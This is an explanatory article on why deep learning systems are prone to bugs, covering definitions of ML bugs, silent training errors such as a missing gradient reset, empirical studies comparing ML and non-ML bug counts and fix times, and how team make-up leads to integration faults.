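# Why deep learning systems are prone to bugs, and which faults recur

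## What counts as a bug in a deep learning system?

A deep learning system is software, such as photo search, speech transcription or a chatbot, in which a neural network does part of the work. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are called weights. In a procedure called training, a program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right ones. People often expect these systems to have more bugs than conventional software because part of their behaviour comes from data rather than from code a programmer wrote, and because many of the people who build them learned statistics or data science before software engineering. Testing that expectation requires counting bugs, and researchers disagree about what to count.

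### How developers build one

Recognising handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise, involves nearly every step of building a deep learning system. Developers first collect images, label each one with the digit it shows, discard the unusable ones and turn the rest into numbers, so that a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a row of 784 values. They then split the data into three parts, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues describe in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field. The network learns from the training data, and developers use the validation data to choose settings. They set the test data aside until the end, when they use it to evaluate the result.

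The next part is the model definition, the code that lays out the network's layers. In the simplest version, a single layer multiplies the 784 values by a 784×10 array of weights to produce ten scores, one per digit. A deep network stacks many layers. Developers rarely write the arithmetic themselves, because the building blocks come from a framework, a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The arrays of numbers that pass through the network are called tensors.

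Training is a loop. The program takes a batch of, say, 32 images, computes their scores, and from these computes the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The framework then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. An optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, moves each one a small step in the opposite direction:

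new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers, are settings that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. Training a digit classifier takes minutes, but training a large language model can occupy hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) for months.

The developers then evaluate the finished model by measuring how often it is right on the test data. If they are satisfied, they deploy it in a product, where it receives new inputs. Test data seldom represent those inputs fully, and running the model on test data doesn't reveal lost data or slow connections. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish this offline testing from online testing of the live system.

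A deep learning system includes a good deal of ordinary software around the model. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) follows an imaginary start-up that sells automatic transcription. Its founders have an excellent speech model but still need a website for uploads, a payment system, a processing queue and secure storage, none of which they know how to build well. Many products now begin with a model that another company trained, and their developers adapt it or only write prompts for it. The steps are the same, but they are spread over several organisations.

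### Bugs, failures and reliability

A bug, or fault, is a human mistake in code, configuration, data or training set-up that makes a system deviate from its requirements. A failure is the visible result, such as a crash, a hang or a wrong output. A bug can remain in the software for a long time before a user reaches the faulty part and triggers a failure.

An ML bug is a bug that affects the machine learning component of a system, as opposed to its interface, database or other ordinary parts. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) classifies bugs by what they affect, wherever the fault is located. For example, it counts a fault in a server's output channel as an ML bug because the fault stopped a model from working properly, even though the channel contains no machine learning. It does not count a fault in the way another project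 displayed its output as an ML bug.

Morovati and colleagues take reliability to mean a system's ability to perform its required function during a specific period of time. The period matters more for deep learning systems than for most software. *ML Operations*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning systems, describes how a deployed model gets worse as its users and their data change, without triggering any alarm. The system becomes less reliable than it was at launch, even though nobody has changed the code or made a new mistake.

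The code can also be correct from the first day while the system is wrong. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, give two ways this happens: someone sets a training parameter badly or trains the network on unbalanced or unrepresentative examples. Kästner's cancer-screening example shows how serious the second can be. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time but misses every case. Correct code can produce such a model, and a developer who checks only overall accuracy will not notice the problem.

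Morovati and colleagues name three levels at which ML bugs arise. The program level is the code that builds and trains the model. The production level is the use of the trained model on live inputs, where a team might convert a customer's audio differently from the training audio. The infrastructure level, for Morovati and colleagues, means the frameworks, and it makes sense to add the compilers, drivers and GPUs on which frameworks depend. Zhang and colleagues instead divide bugs into data, learning program and framework, which gives data faults such as a mislabelled image their own category.

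Training errors can come from below the user's own code, although developers naturally suspect their own program first. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, traced the causes of 88 training errors that had raised no alarm. User code caused 32 percent of them and the framework another 32 percent; mathematical operations and hardware caused 12 percent each, compilers 8 percent, and other factors the rest. The sample leans towards infrastructure, since 70 of the 88 cases came from GitHub issues for popular libraries such as PyTorch, but it does show that faults below the user's code are common enough to take seriously.

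### A loud bug and a quiet one

If the developer of the digit classifier types 748 instead of 784, the program tries to multiply a 32×784 array, which holds the batch of images, by a 748×10 array of weights. Matrix multiplication requires the two inner numbers, here 784 and 748, to match. The framework therefore stops at the first batch with an error message that gives both shapes, and the developer can fix the typo in a minute.

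The other mistake is an omission. PyTorch does not discard the old gradient when it computes a new one; it adds the new one to whatever is already there. Each pass through the training loop therefore needs a call, `zero_grad()`, that resets the gradients to zero. Leave it out and the program runs without complaint. Take one weight that starts at 1.0, a learning rate of 0.1 and a true gradient of 1 at every step:

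| Step | True gradient | Gradient applied | Weight, correct loop | Weight, faulty loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

After three steps the weight has moved twice as far as it should have. Real gradients change as the weight moves, so the faulty loop can also overshoot the best value. Suppose the loss is w²/2, which has gradient w and is lowest at zero. Starting again from 1.0, the correct loop reduces the weight by a tenth at each step and reaches about 0.39 after nine steps. The faulty loop gets closer to zero at first, reaching 0.14 after four steps, against 0.66 for the correct one. But the accumulated gradient carries the weight past zero on the fifth step, and after nine steps it is at about −1.0, as far from zero as it started, and will keep oscillating. Someone who watched only the first few values of the loss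 would conclude that training was going unusually well.

Jiang and colleagues found this omission, which had made training unstable, among beginners' questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Developers sometimes let gradients add up on purpose, to imitate a larger batch than their GPU's memory can hold, so the framework cannot simply forbid the omission, and whether it is a bug depends on what the developer intended.

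A silent bug produces wrong results without a crash or an error message. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, lists examples such as a layer that is defined but never called, or an optimizer created before the developer replaced the network's last layer, so it never updates the new one. In each case the model still trains, but less well than it should. Shape mistakes can also be silent. One developer whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed had loaded image data with the colour channels on the wrong axis, and recalled, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

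Some researchers also count slowdowns as bugs. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, include them among their nine kinds of silent bug in libraries. Jiang and colleagues describe a case in user code where a program enlarged its training images to 1024×1024 pixels instead of the intended 224×224, which gave it about 21 times as many pixels to process. The loss and accuracy kept changing normally, so a developer who didn't know how long an iteration should take would have had little reason to look for a problem.

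### Bug, or just not good enough?

A mistyped number and a missing reset are clearly mistakes. People disagree about whether it is also a mistake when a developer picks a learning rate that works but misses one that would have worked better.

Humbatova and colleagues count this as a fault, and their taxonomy also includes too many layers, too few layers and too little training data. One of their interviewees began with at least four layers in each half of a network, ended with half as many, and got a better model. Another reported that changing the learning rate by a factor of ten or a hundred shifted accuracy by up to 10 to 15 percent. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), which presents a benchmark of bugs for evaluating testing tools, takes a similar position in its list of required properties for a trained model. One of these is "model relevance", which means that the model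 should be no more complicated than its task demands. Surplus layers are a bug by that standard, because an oversized model may fit the noise in its training data.

There are practical reasons for this broad usage. A user who gets bad transcripts does not care whether a missing function call or a poor learning rate caused them, and the developer has to search for both in the same way. Accuracy losses as large as the interviewee reported would also far exceed the effect of many coding errors.

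Kästner takes the opposite view and recommends avoiding the term "model bug". The argument starts from the question "Correct with regard to what?" A function that returns the date after a given date has a specification, so one wrong answer proves a bug, even if nobody fixes it. A cancer classifier has no such specification. People use machine learning because they cannot write down the rule that links an image to a diagnosis, and they accept from the outset that some predictions will be wrong. On this view, a single wrong prediction does not prove a bug, and it is more sensible to ask whether the model fits its purpose well enough.

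This seems right about predictions. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) adds that a misclassified input has many similar inputs close to it that expose the same defect. If each counted as a bug, testers could make the total as large as they liked by trying more inputs.

But Kästner's argument is narrower than the advice suggests, because it concerns only the function that the network has learned. Kästner accepts that machine learning libraries have specifications and that their developers test them much like other software. The same reasoning covers most of the training program. For example, anyone can state the rule "reset the gradients before computing new ones, unless you mean to add them up" and check it without knowing what the model should answer. Both camps can therefore call the missing reset a bug, but they still disagree about whether a poor choice of settings or data counts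 as one.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) counts a problem as a fault if the deep learning component's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error made while developing or training the model. By this test, missing a tumour that no radiologist could have seen in the image is not a fault. The test also gives a reasonable answer on learning rates, provided that someone has defined "adequate". If a team needs 95 percent accuracy, a careless learning rate that leaves the model at 91 percent is a fault, but one that gives 96 percent when a longer search would have found 97 is not.

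Teams often leave that threshold unwritten, so whoever classifies the case, perhaps a researcher reading a forum post years later, has to guess it. Even a written requirement can depend on a choice. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, defines a fairness bug relative to the definition of fairness the developers have adopted, so the same model may have such a bug under one definition and not under another. Researchers also change what they count as a bug to suit their purpose. Jiang and colleagues list poorly chosen hyperparameters among the causes of silent errors but exclude them from the scope of the detection tool they built.

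A count of bugs therefore means little without the rule used to decide what counts as one, and that rule affects counts from developer interviews more than counts from code repositories and forum posts. Of the 375 faults in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, 226 came from interviews and 149 from repositories and forum posts. Kästner would treat two kinds of these faults, a badly sized network and too little training data, as questions of fit rather than bugs. Excluding those two kinds removes 29 of the interview faults, about one in eight, but only one of the other 149.

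Issue reports for conventional software are also often misclassified. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects by hand and found that 33.8 percent were in the wrong category. Many reports labelled as bugs were feature requests, documentation changes or code cleanup. On average, 39 percent of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. A comparison between conventional and deep learning software therefore needs to use the same definition of a bug for both. Some studies have counted a change of learning rate that makes a working model more accurate as a bug fix, although a change that makes a working sorting routine faster would normally count as an improvement.

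## Do deep learning systems have more bugs than conventional software?

Nobody appears to have measured whether deep learning systems contain more bugs than conventional software of similar size. Researchers have instead compared different kinds of bugs inside deep learning projects, timed how long developers take to fix them, and looked for signs of careless code in both kinds of software. People cite all of this work as evidence that deep learning systems are "more bug-prone", but that phrase has at least four meanings, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

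### Four meanings of "more bug-prone"

| Claim | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| Density: there are more bugs per line of code or hour of work | Bug counts, and the amount of code or work that produced them |
| Share: ML components account for a large part of a system's bugs | A sample of the system's bugs, sorted into ML and non-ML |
| Cost: each bug takes more work to fix | Hours spent on each fix, or a substitute such as lines changed |
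| Speed: each bug stays open for longer | The dates on which someone reported and fixed each bug |

Most people who ask this question probably have defect density in mind, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) includes a typical calculation for a conventional Java project. In-house testing found 110 defects in 22,444 lines of code, or 4.90 per thousand lines, and two more were found after release, or 0.089 per thousand. For comparison, the paper cites a 2012 review of 57 studies, in which Java projects averaged 5.9 defects per thousand lines. That review did not consistently record whether defects were found before or after release. The density before release in the 2026 paper's project was 55 times the density after release, so a comparison that mixes the two is useless.

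Lines of code are also an awkward unit for deep learning because a few calls to a framework can define a network with millions of weights, and the training data adds no lines. A training script with two bugs may therefore have a high bug density mainly because it is short. Hours of work would be a fairer unit, but open-source projects rarely record them.

A component's share of a system's bugs is much easier to calculate than its bug density, the number of bugs per thousand lines of code, and people easily mistake one for the other. Suppose a system of 10,000 lines has 100 known bugs, 48 of them in its ML component. If that component has 2,000 lines, its density is 24 and the rest of the system's is 6.5. If it has 6,000 lines, its share of the bugs is still 48 percent, but its density is 8 and the conventional code's is higher, at 13.

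The time a bug stays open can also be out of proportion to the work needed to fix it. A one-line correction may take weeks, mostly spent waiting, if the developer has to retrain a model to test each idea. A trivial bug can stay open for a year because nobody cares about it.

### Half the bugs in 40 projects

The best-known figure on this question comes from Morovati and colleagues, whose definition of an ML bug appears above. They started with 447,948 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub that used TensorFlow, PyTorch or Keras, a framework for building networks that can run on top of TensorFlow. They removed projects that were unpopular, inactive or run by one person, or that had little history, and then examined 300 of the busiest by hand. Only 40 were systems with an ML component. Many of the others were tutorials, or used a framework only to prepare data or run tests. All 40 used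 deep learning, and they included a speech-to-text engine and a simulator for drones and cars.

The 40 projects had 44,342 closed issues and merged pull requests. An issue is a report or question posted on a project's page, and a pull request is a proposed code change, which the developers merge if they accept it. Morovati and colleagues kept the 8,057 whose titles or tags contained a word such as "fix" or "error", and read a sample of 386. They excluded 158 that did not count as bugs under their rules, including users' questions, reports that nobody could reproduce and issues closed without a fix. That left 109 ML bugs and 119 non-ML bugs, so 47.8 percent of the bugs affected ML components.

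The abstract concludes that ML components "are more error-prone than non-ML components". Their share of bugs cannot show this on its own, for the reason given above, so the paper adds that ML components take up only about 10 percent of development time. Morovati and colleagues took that figure from a 2019 article by the software engineering researcher Tim Menzies and did not measure development time in their 40 projects.

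The answer depends almost entirely on that borrowed number. The last three columns of the table below show the ratio of bugs per hour of ML work to bugs per hour of other work, if ML took up 10, 25 or 50 percent of development time. A value below 1 means that ML work would produce fewer bugs per hour.

| Framework used | ML bugs | Non-ML bugs | ML share | Ratio at 10% | Ratio at 25% | Ratio at 50% |
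|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 18 | 41 | 31% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Keras | 8 | 46 | 15% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| PyTorch | 83 | 32 | 72% | 23 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| All | 109 | 119 | 48% | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

If ML work takes up 10 percent of working time, it produces bugs at about eight times the rate of other work. If it took up 50 percent, the two rates would be almost equal.

The ML share, 109 of 228 bugs, is also unstable. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 41 to 54 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because bugs from the same project tend to resemble each other. The share differs between frameworks by far more than the width of that interval. PyTorch projects supplied 83 of the ML bugs, and excluding those projects lowers the share to 23 percent.

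The kind of project is probably a likelier explanation for this than PyTorch itself.

Several of the paper's examples come from PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training runs, where most bugs will affect training. A chatbot platform with a web interface and a message server has many more places for ordinary bugs. The 10 percent figure might be right for the chatbot platform, but it is almost certainly too low for the training library. Applying it to all 40 projects therefore exaggerates the ratio most where the ML share is highest.

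The two figures also measure different things. Morovati and colleagues classify bugs by what they affect, so their ML bugs include some faults in servers, but the hours spent writing those servers presumably do not count as ML development. Dividing the bug figure by the development figure therefore makes ML work look more bug-prone than it is. Morovati and colleagues also discarded reports they could not reproduce, which may have the opposite effect if ML bugs are harder to reproduce than ordinary ones.

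All 40 projects are deep learning systems, so even a perfect version of this study could only compare parts of such systems with each other, not deep learning systems with conventional software. The conclusion in the paper's closing section, that ML bugs are about as prevalent as non-ML bugs, describes the result more accurately than the abstract does.

### Do the fixes take more work?

Morovati and colleagues also compared how developers fixed ML and non-ML bugs. They report the size of each difference as Cliff's delta. Across all pairs of one ML bug and one non-ML bug, this is the proportion in which the ML bug has the higher value minus the proportion in which it has the lower one. It is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values and 1 when every ML bug has a higher value than every non-ML bug.

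| Measure | Cliff's delta | Size of effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of the fix | 0.378 | medium | below 0.000001 |
| Commits in the fix | 0.337 | medium | below 0.001 |
| Collaborators on the fix | 0.272 | small | below 0.001 |
| Lines of code changed | 0.164 | small | 0.033 |
| Files changed | 0.133 | negligible | 0.080 |
| Time from opening to closing | 0.061 | negligible | 0.423 |

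ML bugs needed more commits and involved more people. A commit is one saved set of changes, so a fix with many commits usually went through several rounds of revision. The evidence on the amount of code changed is weaker. The difference in changed files was not statistically significant, although Morovati and colleagues list it as significant in their abstract. The difference in changed lines was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but they ran ten tests on the complexity of fixes. A standard correction for ten tests lowers the threshold to 0.005, and only the differences in commits and collaborators meet it.

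Developers also treated ML fixes more cautiously. They invited colleagues to review 49 percent of ML fixes, compared with 23 percent of other fixes, and merged 14 percent without any review, compared with 38 percent. Morovati and colleagues suggest that ML fixes need knowledge that not everyone on a team has. That is plausible, but review can also add to the other measures, because a reviewer who asks for a clearer variable name or another test becomes a collaborator, and the developer responds with another commit. Some of the extra effort that ML bugs appear to require may therefore come from more careful review.

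The differences between the pooled groups could also come from differences between projects. PyTorch projects supplied 76 percent of the ML bugs but only 27 percent of the non-ML bugs. If a few large PyTorch projects review everything strictly, the ML bugs will have more review, more commits and more collaborators, even if every project treats its ML and non-ML bugs alike. A comparison within each project would settle this, but the paper does not report one.

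The remaining measures showed no clear difference. Developers who fixed ML bugs had made about as many earlier commits as those who fixed non-ML bugs. Developers reopened 5.45 percent of ML issues and 4.2 percent of non-ML issues, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.894). The overall reopening rate, 4.8 percent, is slightly below the 6 to 10 percent that an earlier study found in traditional software. This comparison is the paper's only direct one with conventional systems. It favours deep learning, although different projects and reporting habits could easily account for the difference.

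### Do they stay open for longer?

Morovati and colleagues found no significant difference in the time to fix a bug, but Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2024) did, in *Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects*. They had published their method in advance, so they are less likely to have searched for a measure that gave a positive result.

The study began with 4,524 applied AI projects and narrowed them to 428 active, popular ones written in Python. From these it took 3,133 closed issues that developers had linked to a merged pull request. An issue counted as ML if its title contained one of 280 keywords and its fix changed files that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. For each ML issue, the study drew a random non-ML issue from the same project, which gave 147 of each from 27 projects.

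The median ML issue stayed open for 25 days and the median non-ML issue for 11. The averages were higher, at 101 and 61 days, because a few issues in each group stayed open for years. The fixes were about the same size, with medians of 88 and 80 changed lines (p = 0.46). Lai and colleagues infer that the extra time goes on something other than writing code. They suggest training runs, locating the fault, or long exchanges with the person who reported it, but they did not test these explanations.

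Despite the fourteen-day difference, the two groups overlap heavily. In a random pairing of an ML issue with a non-ML issue, the ML issue took longer about 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The equivalent figure from Morovati and colleagues is 53 percent. These figures correspond to Cliff's delta values of 0.17 and 0.06, with rough 95 percent intervals of 0.04 to 0.30 and −0.09 to 0.21. The intervals overlap so much that the two studies may not conflict, since a modest real difference would produce a significant result in some samples of this size and not in others.

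The studies' different designs could also explain their different answers. Lai and colleagues matched issues within projects, so a slow project contributes equally to both groups. Morovati and colleagues pooled issues across projects, and their ML bugs came mainly from PyTorch projects. If those projects close issues quickly, pooling would hide a delay within each project. Morovati and colleagues also chose the projects with the most closed issues, which probably have more people to deal with a difficult report. Most of Lai and colleagues' 27 projects contributed five ML issues or fewer.

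The two studies also timed different things. Morovati and colleagues tried to keep only real bugs, while Lai and colleagues included enhancements and other tasks. Among the 37 issues that had taken more than 200 days, Lai and colleagues found non-urgent efficiency improvements, code cleanup, and work that required several pull requests. Twenty-three of the 37 were ML issues, so part of the delay may come from optional improvements to models rather than from bugs that were hard to fix. Also, 104 of the 386 items that Morovati and colleagues read were pull requests. If timing for those started when a developer submitted the fix, it left out the time spent finding the fault, which is where a delay would be most likely.

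Sorting issues by keyword is crude, but it is unlikely to have created a false difference between the groups. An ML issue with no keyword in its title, or one fixed with a library outside the three, could end up in the non-ML group. Such mistakes would usually make the groups look more alike.

A third comparison, of frameworks rather than applications, gives weak evidence in the same direction. *Understanding the Nature of System-Related Issues in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Ren and Kästner, 2020) examined problems with performance, memory, configuration and similar qualities in ten ML frameworks and ten conventional ones, such as the user-interface library React. In the ML frameworks, the median issue took 11 days to close and the median patch changed 26 lines, compared with 8 days and 23 lines in the conventional frameworks. Neither difference was significant.

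The one category that did stand out was mismatches between versions or uses of an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. These took a median of 7.5 days to resolve in conventional frameworks and 47 or 57 days in ML frameworks (the paper gives both figures). Ren and Kästner attribute the delay to contributors arguing about whether the behaviour was a bug, and then about how to change functions that many users depended on. The ML sample had only 16 such issues, but they show why a long wait is poor evidence that a bug was hard to fix.

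The three studies make it reasonable to expect ML issues to stay open somewhat longer, but none of them recorded how many hours anyone worked.

### Indirect signs

Some researchers have directly compared ML and conventional projects on features of the code that may lead to bugs. These studies do not count bugs, but they do have a control group, which the comparison by Morovati and colleagues lacks.

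One such feature is self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments in which developers acknowledge a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, compared 318 ML projects with 318 non-ML projects and found about twice as much of it in the ML projects. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the comparison with 159 projects of each kind and found a much smaller gap, with a ratio of 1.27. Such comments made up 4.10 percent of all comments in ML projects, 3.23 percent in non-ML projects and 3.95 percent in projects built around large language models.

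Selvanayagam and colleagues think the narrower gap probably reflects a maturing field with better standard tools, but the ageing of the projects could also explain it. The ML projects came from the collection that Bhatia and colleagues had assembled, and by late 2025 many of their early experimental files had disappeared or stabilised. In 2021 the median file containing admitted debt had acquired it 10 days after its creation, compared with 441 days in the 2025 data. If young ML projects are compared with older conventional ones, a difference caused by project age could therefore look like one caused by machine learning.

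The detection tool is another weak point. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects by hand, and 166 (44 percent) were false alarms. They did not report the same check for the ML or non-ML projects. If the rate were 44 percent in ML projects and 29 percent in non-ML projects, the difference between those two groups would disappear.

Even a correctly flagged comment often has little to do with bugs, since it may be about a missing feature, untidy code or missing documentation. Developers who write "TODO" beside a known weakness may also be more careful than those who leave it unmarked.

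Code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design, such as a function with too many arguments, raise similar difficulties. Automatic tools can search thousands of files for them. In 2020, Simmons and colleagues compared 1,048 data science projects with 1,099 others and found that the data science projects had significantly more functions with too many parameters and local variables. But they suspected that the usual rules might not suit mathematical code. A function that implements a published formula may need a dozen variables, and splitting it up could make it harder to check.

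Newer work has looked for smells specific to machine learning. In *When Code Smells Meet ML*, Recupito, Giordano and colleagues (2024) give the example of a missing gradient reset, which they found in example code for Transformers, a widely used library of language models. This smell is close to being a bug, as the worked example in the previous section showed. Another smell, looping through a table row by row when the data library has a faster built-in function, wastes time but gives the right answer.

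Agh, Cimendag and Wagner (2026), in *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics*, measured both kinds in 279 ML projects. They divided the projects by size and took the median number of smells per thousand lines:

| Project size | ML-specific smells | General Python smells |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.92 | 37.38 |
| Medium | 0.64 | 42.82 |
| Large | 0.39 | 36.48 |

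General smells were 41 to 94 times as common as ML-specific ones. This ratio partly reflects how the study chose and counted smells, so it doesn't show that machine learning adds few problems. The tools searched for 12 ML-specific patterns, while for general smells Agh and colleagues selected the 20 patterns that occurred most often. ML-specific patterns can occur only in code that handles data or models, but the study divides their count by all of a project's lines. It also counts an unused variable the same as a missing gradient reset, although only the missing reset can ruin a training run. The study included no conventional projects, so it cannot show whether 37 general smells per thousand lines is unusual.

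Agh and colleagues also found large differences among ML projects. Data science and traditional ML projects had a median of 1.96 ML-specific smells per thousand lines, about five times the 0.37 in reinforcement learning projects, where a program learns by trial and error. Any comparison with conventional software would therefore depend heavily on which ML projects it included.

The frameworks Ren and Kästner compared differ more clearly in the kinds of problems they have than in how hard those problems are to fix. Memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, made up 30 percent of the sampled issues in ML frameworks and 14 percent in conventional ones. Errors in coordinating parallel tasks made up 13 percent and 4 percent, respectively. Configuration errors were more common in conventional frameworks, at 41 percent compared with 2 percent in ML frameworks. (The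 paper's category counts for conventional frameworks add up to 362 issues, not the stated 332, but the discrepancy does not affect contrasts this large.) Ren and Kästner link the memory and coordination problems to the volume of data that ML frameworks process in parallel.

These percentages cannot show which group has more problems overall. Ren and Kästner used a statistical formula to set the two sample sizes, 121 and 332. The conventional frameworks have the larger sample because they were more varied, so Ren and Kästner chose a stricter margin of error for them. The larger sample does not mean that conventional frameworks are less reliable.

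### What a direct count would require

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted bugs per thousand lines of code, or per hour of work, in deep learning and conventional systems on the same terms. Such a study would have to use one definition of a bug for both and count bugs found in testing separately from those found after release. It would also have to match projects by age and number of users, since a popular project receives more bug reports than an obscure one with the same faults.

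A comparison of bug rates can count only the bugs that somebody has noticed. If deep learning bugs are silent more often than conventional ones, a count of bug reports will understate the number in deep learning systems, and a team that tests its models thoroughly will appear to have more bugs than a team that does not look for them.

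## How does the make-up of the team lead to bugs?

People who expect deep learning systems to have more bugs often blame the mix of people who build them. Data scientists know statistics and how to train a model, software engineers know how to keep a service running, and domain experts, such as radiologists or insurance clerks, know what the data mean. Each group leaves some assumptions about the data, the interfaces or the acceptable accuracy unwritten, because colleagues with the same training would not need to be told. Some of those assumptions are lost when work passes to another group. Nobody knows enough about every part to check the whole system, so a mistake in how two parts fit together can survive even if everyone has checked their own part carefully.

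### A model leaves the notebook

A phone company might want to predict which customers are about to cancel. A data scientist builds the model in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results and is convenient for experiments. One input is the number of minutes each customer called last month. The average is 300 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely customers differ, is 100. If a customer's value is missing, the notebook fills in the average. It then subtracts 300 from each value and divides by 100, so a missing value becomes 0, which represents a typical customer.

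A software engineer rewrites the notebook as a service that scores every customer each night. The new code fills missing values with zero minutes, a common default in business software, and then rescales. A missing value now becomes −3, the same as for a customer who has stopped calling. Suppose the model has learned that each drop of one standard deviation doubles the odds of cancelling. A drop of three then multiplies the odds by eight, so a customer with a 10 percent chance of leaving gets a score of 47 percent.

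The bug doesn't cause a crash, and the team's checks miss it. The data scientist measured accuracy in the notebook, where missing values are filled correctly. The engineer checked that the service answers quickly and always returns a probability. The manager asked for 90 percent accuracy and got it on the test data. Nobody asked customer services, where someone could have explained that the value is missing for people who joined this month, and would have wondered why the company was offering its newest customers a discount to stay. Filling a gap with zero is sensible in a billing system, and the bug exists only because the two programs fill gaps differently.

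A single person writing both programs could make the same mistake, but would have known both rules. The argument that team make-up leads to bugs holds only if this difference often matters in practice.

### Interviews in 28 organisations

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. All the interviewees worked on systems that were in use or meant to be used, and most worked outside the largest technology companies. Twenty-three had ML roles and nine had software engineering roles; the rest included managers, operations staff and domain experts. Nahar and colleagues compared the answers with 61 earlier papers and sent a draft to the interviewees, ten of whom replied and broadly agreed with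 it.

Three points of contact caused the most trouble, and the first was requirements. Thirteen organisations built a model first and a product around it later, thirteen added a model to a planned or existing product, and two developed both in parallel. Teams that started with the model often received some data and a request for high accuracy, but knew little about what the product would do. Teams that started with the product sometimes promised things a model could not do. For example, one project manager wanted to claim that a model had no false positives. Few model teams received any requirements beyond accuracy and data security, and some that had ignored speed or scale ran into problems once the model had to work inside a product. The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer such problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early.

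The most common disagreements were over training data. In most organisations, the people who built the model neither collected nor owned the data. One team received a spreadsheet of 50 rows to build a model from. Another gave several labelling companies the same instructions and got widely differing labels. Eight interviewees described models that looked promising in development but did worse in use because the live data differed from the data the team had been given.

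The third difficulty was fitting the model into the product. The organisations divided this work in very different ways:

| Who puts the model into service | Organisations |
|---|---|
| The model team, which usually gives the product team an interface to call | 18 |
| The product team, using code or model files from the model team | 4 |
| One team, or one person, responsible for both model and product | 5 |
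| A separate deployment team | 1 |

Seventeen interviewees complained about the quality of data scientists' code, and in two organisations engineers had to rewrite it, as in the phone company example. One interviewee described a product team and a model team that had assumed different inputs for the same model and discovered this only late, after a lot of back and forth. Ordinary words also caused confusion. For example, data scientists used "performance" to mean prediction accuracy, while many engineers took it to mean response time.

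The interviews also support the claim that nobody checks the whole system. Members of several model teams said their responsibility ended when they delivered an accurate model, but in several organisations the product team had not planned to test the complete system either. Some companies left this testing to an existing quality assurance team that had never tested an ML product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the system behaved in use.

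But only some of these organisations separate data scientists from engineers. Of the 18 model teams that deployed their own models, five consisted mostly of data scientists with little engineering skill, seven mostly of software engineers who had picked up some data science, and six of a mixture. In the second group, individual engineers lack data science knowledge, and better communication between departments would not fix that. One interviewee said such colleagues did not understand overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples, and that "they just copy-paste code". This could easily lead to API misuse, which means calling a library's functions in a way that breaks its developers' rules.

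Nahar and colleagues were looking for collaboration problems, so it is unsurprising that they found many. They did not count bugs or interview a comparison group of conventional teams, and they acknowledge that poor code and missing documentation also occur in conventional projects. In several organisations they interviewed only one person, so they heard only one side of any disagreement. The interviews make it credible that collaboration problems cause bugs, but cannot show how many.

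### Which difficulties fade with experience?

If missing skills cause much of the trouble, people should have less trouble as they learn. Amershi, Begel and colleagues collected some evidence on this at Microsoft for *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019). They interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning. The 551 who replied included data scientists (42 percent), software engineers (32 percent) and programme managers (17 percent).

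Amershi and colleagues sorted 308 respondents into three groups by years of experience with AI and ranked the challenges each group mentioned most often. Rank 1 is the most frequent challenge, and challenges can tie.

| Challenge | Low experience | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
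| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Changing, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Training and integration, the two challenges closest to the argument about teams, were much less prominent among more experienced respondents. Data problems stayed at the top, and complaints about tools were more prominent. This fits the idea that skill gaps cause real but partly temporary difficulties, although the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. Amershi and colleagues point out that experienced staff also probably get harder assignments, which would make deployment and scale rank higher among their challenges.

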